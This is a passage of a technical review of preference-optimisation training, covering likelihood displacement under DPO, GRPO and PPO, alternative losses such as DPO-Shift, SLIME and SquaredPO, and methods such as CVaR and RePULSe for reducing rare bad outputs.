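To test the original CHES score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback and took 512 pairs around each of five percentiles, from low to high. They trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B with DPO on each subset. In all three models, the log-probability of preferred responses fell more on subsets with higher scores. On the subsets with the lowest scores, preferred responses became more likely, which is further evidence that displacement isn't inevitable. Ranking the same data by edit distance or by the similarity of the two responses' last hidden embeddings didn't predict displacement.

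This is strong evidence that CHES predicts displacement, but weaker evidence about why. High-scoring pairs often had a longer dispreferred response, so length could explain some of the result.

### Training a model to refuse, and getting fewer refusals

The same paper shows that displacement can change what a model writes. Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over other responses, and a reward model broke ties.

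Gemma and Llama already refused most of the requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar falls on held-out prompts. Like the model that learned to prefer "No" to "Never", these models became less likely to give the kind of answer that both responses in a pair shared, in this case a refusal. Training on the models' own outputs didn't prevent this drop.

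They compared three remedies:

- Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards the preferred response's log-probability, prevented the drop.
- Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised the refusal rate by more than the SFT term did.
- Replacing the data with human-labelled responses from a variety of models also prevented the drop, and the preferred responses became more likely.

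Filtering worked about as well when it kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusals fell again when it kept more. Pairs with two refusals or two compliant responses tended to have high CHES scores, and training on either type alone lowered the refusal rate. A much simpler filter that keeps only pairs with one refusal and one compliant response might therefore give some of the same benefit. It would work only where someone can sort responses into clear types, which CHES doesn't require.

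### When a fall is harmless

Razin and colleagues don't claim that displacement is usually catastrophic. Developers have successfully used DPO to improve general instruction following, where many different responses are acceptable. But in mathematics only a few responses are correct, so almost any displacement does harm. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four studies in which DPO tended to worsen performance on mathematics and reasoning.

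A fall in probability can also be too small in absolute terms to matter. The preferred responses in the GPT-2 run began with an average log-probability of −247.2, or a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁷, so the model had almost no chance of generating them even before training. A fall also does no harm if the probability moves to better responses, as it does at the RLHF optimum.

The change in a response's total log-probability doesn't show how that change is spread across its tokens. In a response of 100 tokens, a fall of 61 nats could mean that one token has become practically impossible, in which case the model may give the same answer in slightly different words. It could also mean that every token has lost nearly half its probability, in which case the model's writing may have changed throughout. Each token's probability is also measured given the response's earlier tokens, which the model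 might never produce when writing its own text. The refusal experiment avoids these problems because Razin and colleagues classified new responses written by the trained models.

### Separating the upward and downward pushes

Recorded log-probabilities combine the effects of raising some responses and lowering others. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, separate the two over a whole run. Their method, endpoint probing, works backwards from the finished model:

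1. Let the finished model answer a set of held-out prompts. These answers are the endpoints.
2. Return to a checkpoint saved during training, and compute the gradient of the endpoint loss L_end, which is the average negative log-probability of the endpoints.
3. Compute the gradient of the training loss at the same checkpoint, split into an upward part that raises some responses and a downward part that lowers others.
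4. Take the inner product of ∇L_end with the gradient of each part.

If the inner product is positive, a small training step on that part of the loss makes the final answers more likely. Gradients add, so the scores of the two parts sum to the score of the whole loss. In checks on DPO and PPO checkpoints, the scores matched the actual effect of one gradient step almost perfectly.

They applied the method to DPO, PPO, GRPO and negative preference optimization (NPO), which removes unwanted knowledge from a model by only pushing responses down. "Toward" and "away" in the table refer to the final answers:

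| Method | Upward part | Downward part | Whole loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | none | toward | toward |
| DPO, prompts from the training dataset | toward | no clear effect | toward |
| DPO, prompts from another dataset | toward, later away | away, later toward | toward |
| PPO | toward | away | near zero, slightly away |
| GRPO | toward | away | varies |

The NPO result, from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, is nearly guaranteed by arithmetic. The changes in the endpoint loss over all steps must add up to the difference in that loss between the first and last models, and the last model gives its own answers a high probability. When a run only pushes probabilities down, that push must account for the total change.

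For DPO, Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B on UltraFeedback and took prompts for the endpoints from either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF. On the HH-RLHF prompts, the two parts exchanged roles during training, between steps 120 and 150 in Qwen. The part with a negative score was still useful, since removing the downward part early in training or the upward part late lowered the model's win rate. Wang and colleagues conclude that each part restrains the other.

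PPO and GRPO showed no such exchange. The PPO runs used the same two base models, and the GRPO runs used Gemma and Qwen models on tool use and mathematics. The downward part opposed the final answers throughout. Wang and colleagues interpret this as keeping the model open to alternatives, but acknowledge that the scores don't show whether those alternatives are better.

The arithmetic that explains the NPO result also casts doubt on the PPO scores. Training must on balance have raised the probability of the final answers, unless the starting model already gave them as much probability as the finished model does. Yet the score for the whole loss was slightly negative. The scores probably miss some of the change because they leave out the KL penalty and assume plain gradient steps, whereas the training runs used AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter.

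Wang and colleagues also ran DPO online, with a reward model ranking two new responses to each prompt before every update. The upward and downward parts switched roles much as in offline DPO, which suggests that the pattern depends more on the loss than on whether the data are on-policy. But the evidence comes from a single run, and they computed the scores on a fixed set of pairs collected throughout that run.

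They use these results to dispute accounts built on a single update, mainly Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect. They accept that one downward push moves probability toward outputs that are already likely. But they object that the model keeps changing and the upward pushes interfere, so these small movements don't necessarily add up to a stable direction. Extending the single-update account to DPO and PPO can therefore be misleading.

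The two accounts are more compatible than this suggests. The outputs a model favours early in training may differ from its final answers, so squeezing toward those early outputs could look like movement away from the endpoints. Ren and Sutherland also looked beyond a single update, tracking the most likely tokens over eight epochs and finding that their probability rose. Endpoint probing can't confirm or refute that observation, because it measures movement toward one set of responses, not where the lost probability goes.

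### Displacement in GRPO

GRPO trains on responses the policy has just written, but the correct ones can lose probability too. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They had each model write eight answers per problem and kept the problems with both correct and incorrect answers. For each of these problems, they started from the original model, made one GRPO update and measured the change in the average log-probability of the correct answers.

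In the DeepSeek model, the correct answers to a significant share of the problems became less likely, and in the two Qwen models, the probability of many correct answers barely rose. Deng and colleagues call both outcomes "lazy likelihood displacement", a broader term than Razin and colleagues' because it includes small increases. When Deng and colleagues ignored the incorrect answers during the update, the probability of the correct ones rose much more on most problems.

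The smallest gains came on problems where the incorrect answers were nearly right. One problem was to count the odd primes below 30. An incorrect answer lists the primes correctly but leaves 29 out of its list of odd numbers, so it gives 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises every token of this answer equally, including the steps it shares with correct answers. As with CHES, the similarity of hidden embeddings predicted which problems would be affected. A score based on this similarity identified half of the ten most affected problems for the DeepSeek model, compared with 17.5% for a random ranking.

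Ignoring incorrect answers during training didn't produce a better model. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 19.1% on five mathematics benchmarks before training, 41.1% after GRPO and 39.8% after training on correct answers alone. A single problem on AIME 2024, a 30-question exam, accounts for about half of the 1.3-point gap between the two methods, so the gap is weak evidence that penalizing incorrect answers helps. But the results do show that larger gains in the log-probability of correct answers needn't lead to higher scores.

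In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) followed whole training runs, rather than single updates, in which Qwen2.5 models learned to answer questions with a search engine. In one run, the log-probability of correct responses stayed flat at first, then declined steadily from about step 60 to step 120 while the reward kept rising. It then dropped sharply, the gradients became very large, and training collapsed. All four models they tested, with 3 or 7 billion parameters, collapsed within 300 steps.

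Reward can rise while log-probabilities fall because a question can have many correct responses. A model that gives 300 correct responses a probability of 0.003 each succeeds more often than one that gives 100 correct responses a probability of 0.005 each, though each response is less likely. The decline before step 120 may therefore have been harmless in itself.

Deng and colleagues instead see the fall in log-probability as the start of a feedback loop, in which less likely responses produce larger gradients, which cause further falls. Correct steps that also appear in incorrect responses again seem to contribute. By training step 140, about 60% of incorrect responses began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct response, so GRPO was penalising good searches. Adding a penalty for falls in log-probability prevented the collapse, which supports their explanation, although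 such a penalty also limits changes to the policy more generally.

The models' predictions in the search runs became more spread out before the collapse, whereas predictions in Ren and Sutherland's DPO runs became more peaked. The models in the search runs eventually produced random, nonsensical tokens.

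## Experiments that change the loss or the reference model

Preferred responses often become less likely during DPO, but researchers can't tell from the recorded log-probabilities alone which part of the loss is responsible. Changing one part and retraining is a better test. If the term that lowers the probability of the dispreferred response also lowers that of the preferred one, weakening that term should stop the decline. If the decline is harmful, stopping it should also produce a better model. Most of these experiments come from people testing their own loss, often against baselines they had less reason to tune. Independent tests are therefore stronger evidence, but there are few of them.

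### Two directions and two weights

*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) gives a common form for these losses. If a loss depends on the policy only through the log-probabilities of the two responses, a training step is:

change in parameters = η × (d_w s_w − d_l s_l)

The vectors s_w and s_l are the gradients of ln π(y_w) and ln π(y_l). The "incentive coefficients" d_w and d_l measure how fast the loss falls as y_w becomes more likely and as y_l becomes less likely, respectively. All such losses therefore move the model along the same two directions and differ only in d_w and d_l. This follows from the chain rule rather than from experiments, but it limits what a new loss can do.

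DPO always sets d_w equal to d_l. Whether that makes the preferred response rise depends on how much the two gradients overlap. For a small step, ln π(y_w) changes in proportion to d_w‖s_w‖² − d_l(s_w · s_l), and ln π(y_l) in proportion to d_w(s_w · s_l) − d_l‖s_l‖². Suppose that ‖s_w‖² is 100, ‖s_l‖² is 200 and the overlap s_w · s_l is 120. With d_w fixed at 1, the changes are:

| d_l | Preferred | Dispreferred | Margin |
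|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −20 | −80 | +60 |
| 0.7 | +16 | −20 | +36 |
| 0.5 | +40 | +20 | +20 |

Equal weights make both responses less likely. With d_l at 0.7, the preferred response becomes more likely and the dispreferred one less likely, but the margin grows more slowly. At 0.5, the dispreferred response becomes more likely. Any d_l between 0.6 and 0.83 works for this pair, and every pair whose gradients overlap without being parallel has such a range. But the range differs from pair to pair, and training on other pairs also changes the probabilities of both responses, so one ratio is unlikely to suit a whole dataset.

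### Anchoring the preferred response

The first remedies raised d_w. In 2024 Pal and colleagues, with a method called DPO-Positive or DPOP, and Pang and colleagues, in work on reasoning, both added a term for the likelihood of the preferred response. In its simplest form the loss becomes:

L = L_DPO − λ ln π(y_w)

Adding a supervised loss on the preferred response, with weight λ, adds a constant λ to d_w. DPO's contribution to d_w shrinks as the margin grows, but λ stays the same, so the loss keeps pushing up the preferred response's probability late in training. However, λ has to be tuned, and the added term trains the model to imitate the dataset's preferred responses even when they are poor. A term of this kind prevented the drop in refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

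Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, combine an anchor with protection for the dispreferred response. Their loss has no reference model and three parts:

L = −λ_w ln π(y_w) + λ_l × average over tokens t in y_l of [softplus(−ln π(t) − δ)]^p + margin term

Softplus, ln(1 + e^z), is a smooth version of the larger of z and zero. With the paper's settings of δ = 1.25 and p = 2.5, the bracket equals 0.04 for a token with a probability of 0.9, 21 for one at 0.01 and 179 for one at 0.0001. The second part therefore raises the probability of tokens in the dispreferred response that have become very unlikely. The margin term still widens the gap between the two responses, but only until the preferred one leads by 1.5 nats per token.

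They fine-tuned three base models on a third of UltraFeedback and used the rest for preference training. On MT-Bench, a judge model scores answers to 80 multi-turn questions out of 10. On Arena-Hard, a judge compares answers to difficult prompts with those of a baseline model. SimPO, another loss without a reference model, is a second comparison:

| Model and test | SFT | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
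| Llama3.2-3B, MT-Bench | 4.56 | 4.92 | 4.22 | 5.49 |
| Llama3.2-3B, Arena-Hard | 7.5 | 11.1 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, MT-Bench | 5.40 | 5.30 | 5.72 | 5.93 |
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard | 32.1 | 39.0 | 25.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma3-4B, MT-Bench | 4.71 | 5.15 | 5.03 | 6.15 |
| Gemma3-4B, Arena-Hard | 7.6 | 11.8 | 0.7 | 13.1 |

SLIME scores higher in every MT-Bench comparison. On Arena-Hard, the differences between SLIME and DPO scores are about as large as the reported errors, and DPO scores higher on Llama.

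Afanasyev and Iov repeated the Gemma run with one part removed at a time. Without the anchor, the MT-Bench score fell from 6.15 to 5.21, about the same as DPO's. Without the protection for dispreferred tokens, it fell to 5.74. But keeping that protection and changing p to 1, 1.5, 2 or 3 gave scores between 5.66 and 5.86, so a small change in p lowered the score about as much as removing the protection altogether. These results come from a single random seed, and they offer some evidence that the anchor helps and almost none that the protection does. Afanasyev and Iov attribute the gains to preserved likelihood, but they report no log-probabilities that would confirm this.

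### Weakening the push on the dispreferred response

The same change of ratio is possible from the other side, by lowering d_l. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the dispreferred response's term by a number f between 0 and 1. Writing u for ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)], the distance a response has moved from the reference model, their loss is:

L = −ln σ(βu_w − fβu_l)

Besides weakening the push, f makes the loss depend on the level of the two probabilities. If both log-probabilities fall by 100 nats, the DPO loss doesn't change, but with f = 0.9, u_w − fu_l falls by 10, so the loss rises and training counteracts the fall. With f above 1 the effect reverses, and training can lower the loss by making both responses less likely. This probably explains why Llama-3-8B soon produced unreadable text when Yang, Jiang and colleagues trained it with f = 1.05.

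For one training step, the difference from DPO is provably proportional to 1 − f, and its direction depends on the gradient overlap. In a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, the overlap was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs, so a weaker push against the dispreferred response would help the preferred response in those pairs. But it would also slow the growth of the margin for 81.7% of all test pairs. The trained models showed the same trade-off, since lowering f from 0.95 to 0.5 made preferred responses more likely but caused the model's implied rewards to rank fewer test pairs correctly.

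A fixed f weakens the push on every pair. *Gradient-Gated DPO* weakens it only for dispreferred responses that are already improbable, where the squeezing effect should be worst. The loss replaces f with a gate:

g = σ(α(s − τ))

Here, s is the geometric mean of the dispreferred response's token probabilities. With the default settings, τ = 0.1 and α = 50, the gate is 0.92 when s is 0.15, 0.5 when s is 0.1 and 0.08 when s is 0.05. A second version bases s on the response's least likely tokens. Since the gate also shrinks the margin in the loss, the logistic weight decreases more slowly and the loss keeps pushing up the preferred response's probability.

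The gate's developers compared it with other methods on Pythia-410M and 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. For those other methods this is an outside test. The changes from the SFT model, in nats, were:

| Method | Preferred | Dispreferred | Unrelated responses | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −26.4 | −27.6 | +14.5 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.6 | −25.4 | −25.1 | +14.8 |
| IPO | −1.0 | −9.4 | −7.8 | +8.5 |
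| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | −6.7 | −3.0 | +7.8 |
| DPO with the gate | +1.2 | −7.3 | −1.4 | +8.5 |

Cal-DPO adds a term that holds the implied rewards near fixed targets. DPO-Shift barely differed from DPO here, which would be expected if f stayed close to 1. Ren and Sutherland's remedy, fine-tuning on both responses before DPO, didn't help the preferred responses either, and their log-probability fell by 12.2 nats.

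The IPO row is the most informative about causes. Like DPO, IPO pushes the two responses with equal weights, but it aims for a finite margin. That difference alone removed over 90% of the fall in the log-probability of preferred responses. They lost 0.11 nats for each nat of margin under IPO, compared with 0.82 under DPO. Much of the fall under DPO therefore seems to happen after the margin has passed the point where IPO would stop. This fits the idea behind the gate, but IPO achieves most of the effect with a simpler change.

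Displacement also varied widely between models. On HH-RLHF, DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred responses by 6.2 nats in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 nats in LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, it raised the log-probability by 1.1 nats in LLaMA-7B. With the gate, preferred responses became more likely in all eight combinations of model and dataset.

Both methods treat a response as a unit, although a bad answer usually contains plenty of good text. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, give each token of the dispreferred response its own weight:

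w_t = σ(−s_t / max|s|)

The score s_t measures how much the token's gradient overlaps with the gradient of the preferred response, or with the average gradient of all preferred responses in the dataset, whichever overlap is larger. In one example, the rejected answer misclassifies chemical oxides, and the word "acid" gets a low weight where it is correct and a high one where it is wrong. The formula keeps all weights between 0.27 and 0.73, with an average of 0.489, so it also roughly halves the overall push.

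A 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model trained with GAW-PO on about 209,000 pairs averaged 42.0 on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering, compared with 41.0 for DPO. But GAW-PO used a learning rate five times that of the DPO baseline, which may account for the gain. Computing GAW-PO's weights also took 63 GPU-hours, more than the 40 needed for training.

A second experiment is more convincing, because both methods used the same learning rate while β varied from 0.2 down to 0.002. DPO was best near 0.02 and lost almost all of its ability at 0.002, whereas GAW-PO reached its highest score there. At that β, Dutulescu and colleagues also replaced their token weights with simpler ones:

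| Weights on dispreferred tokens | Average score |
|---|---|
| GAW-PO | 47.8 |
| 0.489 for every token | 45.7 |
| Random between 0 and 1 | 44.5 |
| SFT model, for comparison | 39.9 |

The version with equal weights is the DPO-Shift loss with f = 0.489, so this experiment is also a successful outside test of DPO-Shift. Roughly halving the downward push on dispreferred outputs was enough for training to leave the model well above its starting point instead of ruining it. Choosing the tokens carefully added another 2.1 points. More than half of that gain came from one coding test, HumanEval+, where the score rose from 62.4 to 75.4. Scores on that test may be fragile, since a variant of GAW-PO that grouped the preferred gradients into two clusters scored 63.0, while variants with four and eight clusters scored about 75.6.

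### Changing the divergence

Pipano and colleagues attribute the problem to the KL penalty. They prove that the DPO loss fits two objectives equally well. The RLHF objective penalises changes to all responses, while the other penalises changes only to responses in the dataset and can have a quite different optimum.

In the second objective, each training response adds a penalty of π_ref × f(t), where t is its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model, π_ref. For KL, f(t) = t ln t, so the penalty is smallest at t = 1/e, where the response has about 37% of its reference probability, instead of at t = 1, where its probability is unchanged. If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as that of every training response, the optimum leaves all training responses, including the preferred ones, at or below 37% of their reference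 probability. Such a response almost certainly exists, because a dataset usually contains only two of the vast number of possible responses to each prompt.

Their remedy is a function whose lowest point is at t = 1 or above, which removes this incentive. The condition is necessary for preventing displacement, but they don't prove that it is sufficient. They chose f(t) = (ln t)²/2, which isn't convex, and called the result SquaredPO. Its loss is:

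L = −ln σ(βu_w e^(−u_w) − βu_l e^(−u_l))

The exponentials make this loss restrain the model much more tightly than DPO does. With β = 0.01, a fall of 5 nats in the dispreferred response already produces an implied reward of −7.4, where the training signal has nearly vanished. DPO would need a fall of about 740 nats to reach the same reward. Because ue^(−u) is highest at u = 1, the loss also pushes a preferred response's probability back down once it is more than 2.7 times its probability under the reference model.

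They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and compared SquaredPO with DPO and χPO, an earlier loss whose f combines KL with a chi-squared penalty and has its lowest point at t = 0.57. GPT-4 judged the summaries against those of the starting model:

| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

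After four epochs, the ranking of the losses matches the theory, with the loss whose minimum is furthest below 1 performing worst. The log-probabilities are also consistent with the theory, since those of preferred responses fell under both DPO and SquaredPO, but much less under SquaredPO. Of the preferred responses whose log-probability fell in the first epoch, 99.6% kept falling in every later epoch under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

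However, SquaredPO's win rate against the model it started from never exceeded about 51%. A loss that holds the policy close to the reference model will avoid deterioration, but it may not teach the model much. After one epoch, DPO matched or slightly beat SquaredPO on general benchmarks. For example, DPO scored 7.925 on MT-Bench and SquaredPO scored 7.924. Pipano and colleagues note that they used standard DPO settings without tuning them for SquaredPO, so a better-tuned version might learn more.

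### Varying, replacing and removing the reference model

Dutulescu and colleagues' sweep is also an ablation of β, and DPO's collapse at low values shows that the reference model protects the policy mainly by determining when the updates fade. At a β of 0.002, the margin has to grow 50 times as far as at 0.1 before the logistic weight fades by the same amount. A small β also makes each gradient smaller, but the AdamW optimiser they used largely cancels this. DPO therefore keeps updating the policy at almost full strength long after the two responses are far apart.

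Replacing the reference model with the current policy during training removes some of the protection provided by the shrinking logistic weight. It resets the margin's growth to zero and the weight to 0.5, so a pair whose weight had fallen to 0.01 is then weighted 50 times as heavily.

Some losses have no reference model at all. SimPO, which Meng and colleagues proposed in 2024, compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses and asks for a fixed lead:

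L = −ln σ( (β/|y_w|) ln π(y_w) − (β/|y_l|) ln π(y_l) − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response. ORPO, from the same year, also works without a reference model. As in DPO, the SimPO loss doesn't change if both averages fall by the same amount, so removing the reference model doesn't rule out displacement.

Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, compared SimPO with DPO and with a length-normalised version of DPO that they call LN-DPO. LN-DPO differs from SimPO only in the required lead, which it takes from the reference model separately for each pair. Comparing these two therefore isolates the reference model, and comparing DPO with LN-DPO isolates the treatment of length. Using about 86,000 GPU-hours, they trained Phi-3 Medium with many combinations of settings on one safety dataset and tested it on another. The best run of each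 method gave:

| | DPO | LN-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the SFT model | 55 | 41 | 44 |
| Response length in tokens | 120 | 101 | 92 |
| Win rate against the SFT model | 60.7% | 62.0% | 63.7% |

Removing the reference model slightly raised both the divergence, from 41 to 44, and the win rate. Normalising for length had a larger effect on divergence, and SimPO stayed closer to the SFT model than DPO did, although its loss does not include that model. The win rates are based on a reward model's judgments, and differences this small could reflect that model's biases. The result is from 2024 and covers only one base model.

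Looking only at the best runs makes DPO look too good, because its scores dropped sharply between its best run and its 75th-percentile run, while those of the other two methods dropped less. SimPO can also perform badly. In Afanasyev and Iov's experiments, it scored below the SFT model in three of six comparisons. They blame the lack of an anchor, but they also set γ to 0.2, and the lowest value that Ahrabian and colleagues tried was 0.5. The poor results may therefore be due more to this setting than to the loss.

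### Whether preventing displacement improves behaviour

These experiments leave little doubt that changing the loss can keep preferred responses likely. The evidence that this improves the model is much weaker, and the DPO-Shift results are the clearest reason for doubt. Yang, Jiang and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, on held-out preferred responses. It was 19.0 after DPO and 4.5 after DPO-Shift with f = 0.95, so a typical token was about four times as likely after DPO-Shift. Yet at f = 0.95 neither of their models beat DPO on MT-Bench. Llama-3-8B scored 6.44, compared with 6.51 for DPO, and Qwen2-7B tied at 6.88.

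The DPO-Shift experiments covered 16 fixed values and schedules for f. Seven beat DPO on Llama and three on Qwen, which doesn't indicate a general improvement. DPO-Shift did better in a head-to-head comparison, but the judge model was also given the dataset's preferred answer and favored responses close to it. This gives an advantage to a method that makes such answers more likely.

To test the gate, GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compared responses to 30 prompts. They favoured the gated model in all 32 combinations of judge, model, loss and gate, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%. The consistency is encouraging, but with 30 prompts each win rate has a standard error of about nine percentage points, and the 32 results aren't independent because they reuse the same prompts.

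Dutulescu and colleagues ran several older losses as baselines, which makes theirs the broadest outside comparison. With the same data and learning rate, DPO averaged 41.0 on their benchmarks, IPO 40.7 and SimPO 40.6. IPO had nearly eliminated displacement in Pythia-410M, but here it scored no higher than DPO. Displacement may have been mild to begin with, but the paper doesn't report log-probabilities for these runs.

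The large gains appear where plain DPO fails outright, which happens after four epochs on the Reddit summaries, at a β of 0.002, or when refusals lose probability. Even there, most of the successful losses also constrain the policy in other ways, so the benefit may come as much from changing the policy less as from keeping preferred responses more probable. For a single epoch at a well-chosen β, there is little reason to replace DPO's loss unless the preferred and dispreferred responses share a behaviour that the developer needs to preserve.

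## Experiments on rare undesired outputs

Benchmark scores and win rates measure a model's typical responses. A model could improve on all of them and still give a dangerous answer once in a million responses. RLHF and DPO both have trouble with outputs this rare, for different reasons.

### Why average reward misses rare failures

Suppose a model gives a bad output with probability one in a million, and the output's reward is 10 below average. Eliminating this output would raise the average reward by 0.00001. If rewards have a standard deviation of 2, a test on 10,000 responses measures the average with a standard error of 0.02, which is 2,000 times larger than the improvement.

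On-policy training can also miss rare outputs, because a policy-gradient update directly lowers the probability of a response only when the policy generates it. If an output has a probability of 10⁻⁶, the chance that it appears at least once in 100,000 training samples is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000, or about 10%. In a billion queries after release, it would appear about 1,000 times. Most training runs of this size would therefore never directly lower the probability of an output that users will see.

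Training also reduces the probability of a bad output more slowly as that output becomes rarer. In a simple model that has a separate score for each output, where one output is bad and all the others have the same reward, the log-probability of the bad output falls on average at a rate proportional to its probability. If reducing the probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes 1,000 steps, the next tenfold reduction takes about 10,000 steps and the one after that about 100,000. The probability can fall faster in a real network, because penalising one response also affects similar ones. Zhao and colleagues note that the probability of an unsampled output can fall in this way, or because other outputs gain probability.

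Offline DPO pushes down the probability of every dispreferred response in the dataset, even one that the policy would almost never generate, but affects other bad outputs only through generalisation. A developer who already knows about a rare failure can add examples of it to the data. But if the pairs come from the model's own ordinary responses, a set of 60,000 dispreferred responses has only about a 6% chance of including an output that occurs once in a million responses.

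### Objectives that focus on the worst outputs

One remedy is to replace average reward with a measure of how bad the worst outputs are, usually conditional value at risk (CVaR). *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) defines the value at risk at level α as the lowest reward z for which at least a share α of responses score z or less. CVaR is then the average reward of the responses that score no higher than this value. At α = 0.01, it is roughly the average reward of the worst 1% of responses.

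Suppose model A earns a reward of 1 on 99% of its responses and −5 on the rest, while model B always earns 0.9. A has the higher average, 0.94, but its CVaR at 1% (the average reward over its worst 1% of responses) is −5, while B's is 0.9. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) argues for using CVaR in RLHF because good responses can offset toxic ones when training constrains only an average. Its method starts with mild risk settings and all the data, so that the policy first learns to produce successful responses and not merely harmless ones. The paper reports that the resulting policies also outperform ordinary RLHF over all prompts.

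CVaR gives rare failures more weight but doesn't make them easier to find. With α = 0.01, the one-in-a-million output makes up 0.01% of the worst 1%, so eliminating it raises CVaR by about 0.001, which is 100 times its effect on the average but still very small. If the training program samples from the policy and keeps only the worst 1%, it discards 99 of every 100 responses. Lowering the rewards of bad outputs further doesn't make them easier to find either, since the new reward matters only for outputs that the policy generates.

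### Searching for bad outputs during training

Zhao and colleagues designed RePULSe to solve the sampling problem. It trains a second language model, the proposal, to produce outputs that the reward model scores badly, and then lowers the policy's probability of giving those outputs. The proposal aims at this target distribution:

σ(y) ∝ π(y) × exp(−k r(y))

This resembles the formula for the RLHF optimum, but with the sign of the reward reversed and the current policy in place of the reference model. The constant k sets how strongly the target concentrates on low rewards. If a one-in-a-million output has a reward 1 lower than every other output, its share of the target is 2.2% at k = 10 and 99.8% at k = 20. Because the target includes π(y), it gives more weight to bad outputs that the policy is relatively likely to produce, and it changes as the policy learns.

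Each training step has four parts:

1. The proposal q, which can start as a copy of the policy, generates several responses to a prompt.
2. The program updates q to reduce KL(σ ‖ q). This divergence is large when q misses a kind of output that the target includes, so the update encourages q to cover many kinds of bad output.
3. The program weights each of q's responses in proportion to π(y) exp(−k r(y)) / q(y), which corrects for the difference between the proposal and its target.
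4. The policy generates its own responses, and the program updates it with both sets.

With a as the weight on the extra push, the policy's update is:

change in parameters = η × { average over π of (r(y) − b) ∇ ln π(y) − a × average over σ of ∇ ln π(y) }

The first average is the ordinary policy-gradient update, and the second lowers the probability of bad outputs. Zhao and colleagues chose this second term over Welleck and colleagues' unlikelihood penalty because that penalty weakens for tokens that are already improbable. But strongly lowering the probability of improbable outputs also causes squeezing, so the ordinary update has to keep good responses likely. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the best values of a were usually between 0.1 and 0.2. Larger values reduced average performance too much, and smaller ones did little to remove bad outputs.

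### An experiment with an exact answer

To measure very small probabilities without sampling error, Zhao and colleagues made the task tiny. DistilGPT2, a small language model, completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward, and an output counted as bad if it contained any token from a short list, mostly of swear words. The total probability of a bad output is then:

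P(bad first token) + Σ P(first token) × P(bad second token | first token)

The sum runs over the roughly 50,000 first tokens that aren't on the list, so a computer can work it out exactly.

An experiment compared RePULSe with PPO and REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. PPO and REINFORCE quickly reduced the probability of bad outputs at the start but made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower level. The average rewards were nearly identical, so average reward alone would not have shown the difference.

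This is clear evidence for the sampling explanation, but the trained policy wasn't useful. Its typical outputs included "member member" and "contributor contributor", which the classifier labeled harmless. With a strong KL penalty, the policy produced more natural outputs, such as "college professor". RePULSe still produced fewer bad outputs than REINFORCE with extra penalties for low rewards, at a similar average reward after subtracting the KL penalty.

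### Tests with longer outputs

Two further experiments used 20,000 prompts, some of them requests for harmful content and others ordinary questions. Since nobody can list every bad response, Zhao and colleagues counted a response as bad if its reward fell below a threshold:

| | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Longest output | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of rewards | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 |
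| Threshold for a bad output | −5 | −7 |
| KL coefficient | 0.2 | 2 |
| Test responses per trained model | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Training runs per setting | 10 | 5 |

RePULSe samples responses from both the proposal and the policy, which roughly doubles the sampling for each update. For a fair comparison, every method had the same total number of samples, so RePULSe made only half as many policy updates. It still gave a better trade-off between average return (reward minus the KL penalty) and the rate of bad outputs. With SmolLM, the advantage appeared at the lower rates of bad outputs. Using CVaR to measure the worst outputs led to similar conclusions. RePULSe also seemed to make the models more resistant to adversarial prompts.

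The failures in these tests weren't extremely rare. For the CVaR comparison, Zhao and colleagues used the worst 0.01% of SmolLM's responses and the worst 0.3% of Llama's, because their rewards were similar to those of the bad outputs. That suggests bad-output rates of about 1 in 10,000 for SmolLM and 3 in 1,000 for Llama. Only the DistilGPT2 experiment measured much smaller probabilities.

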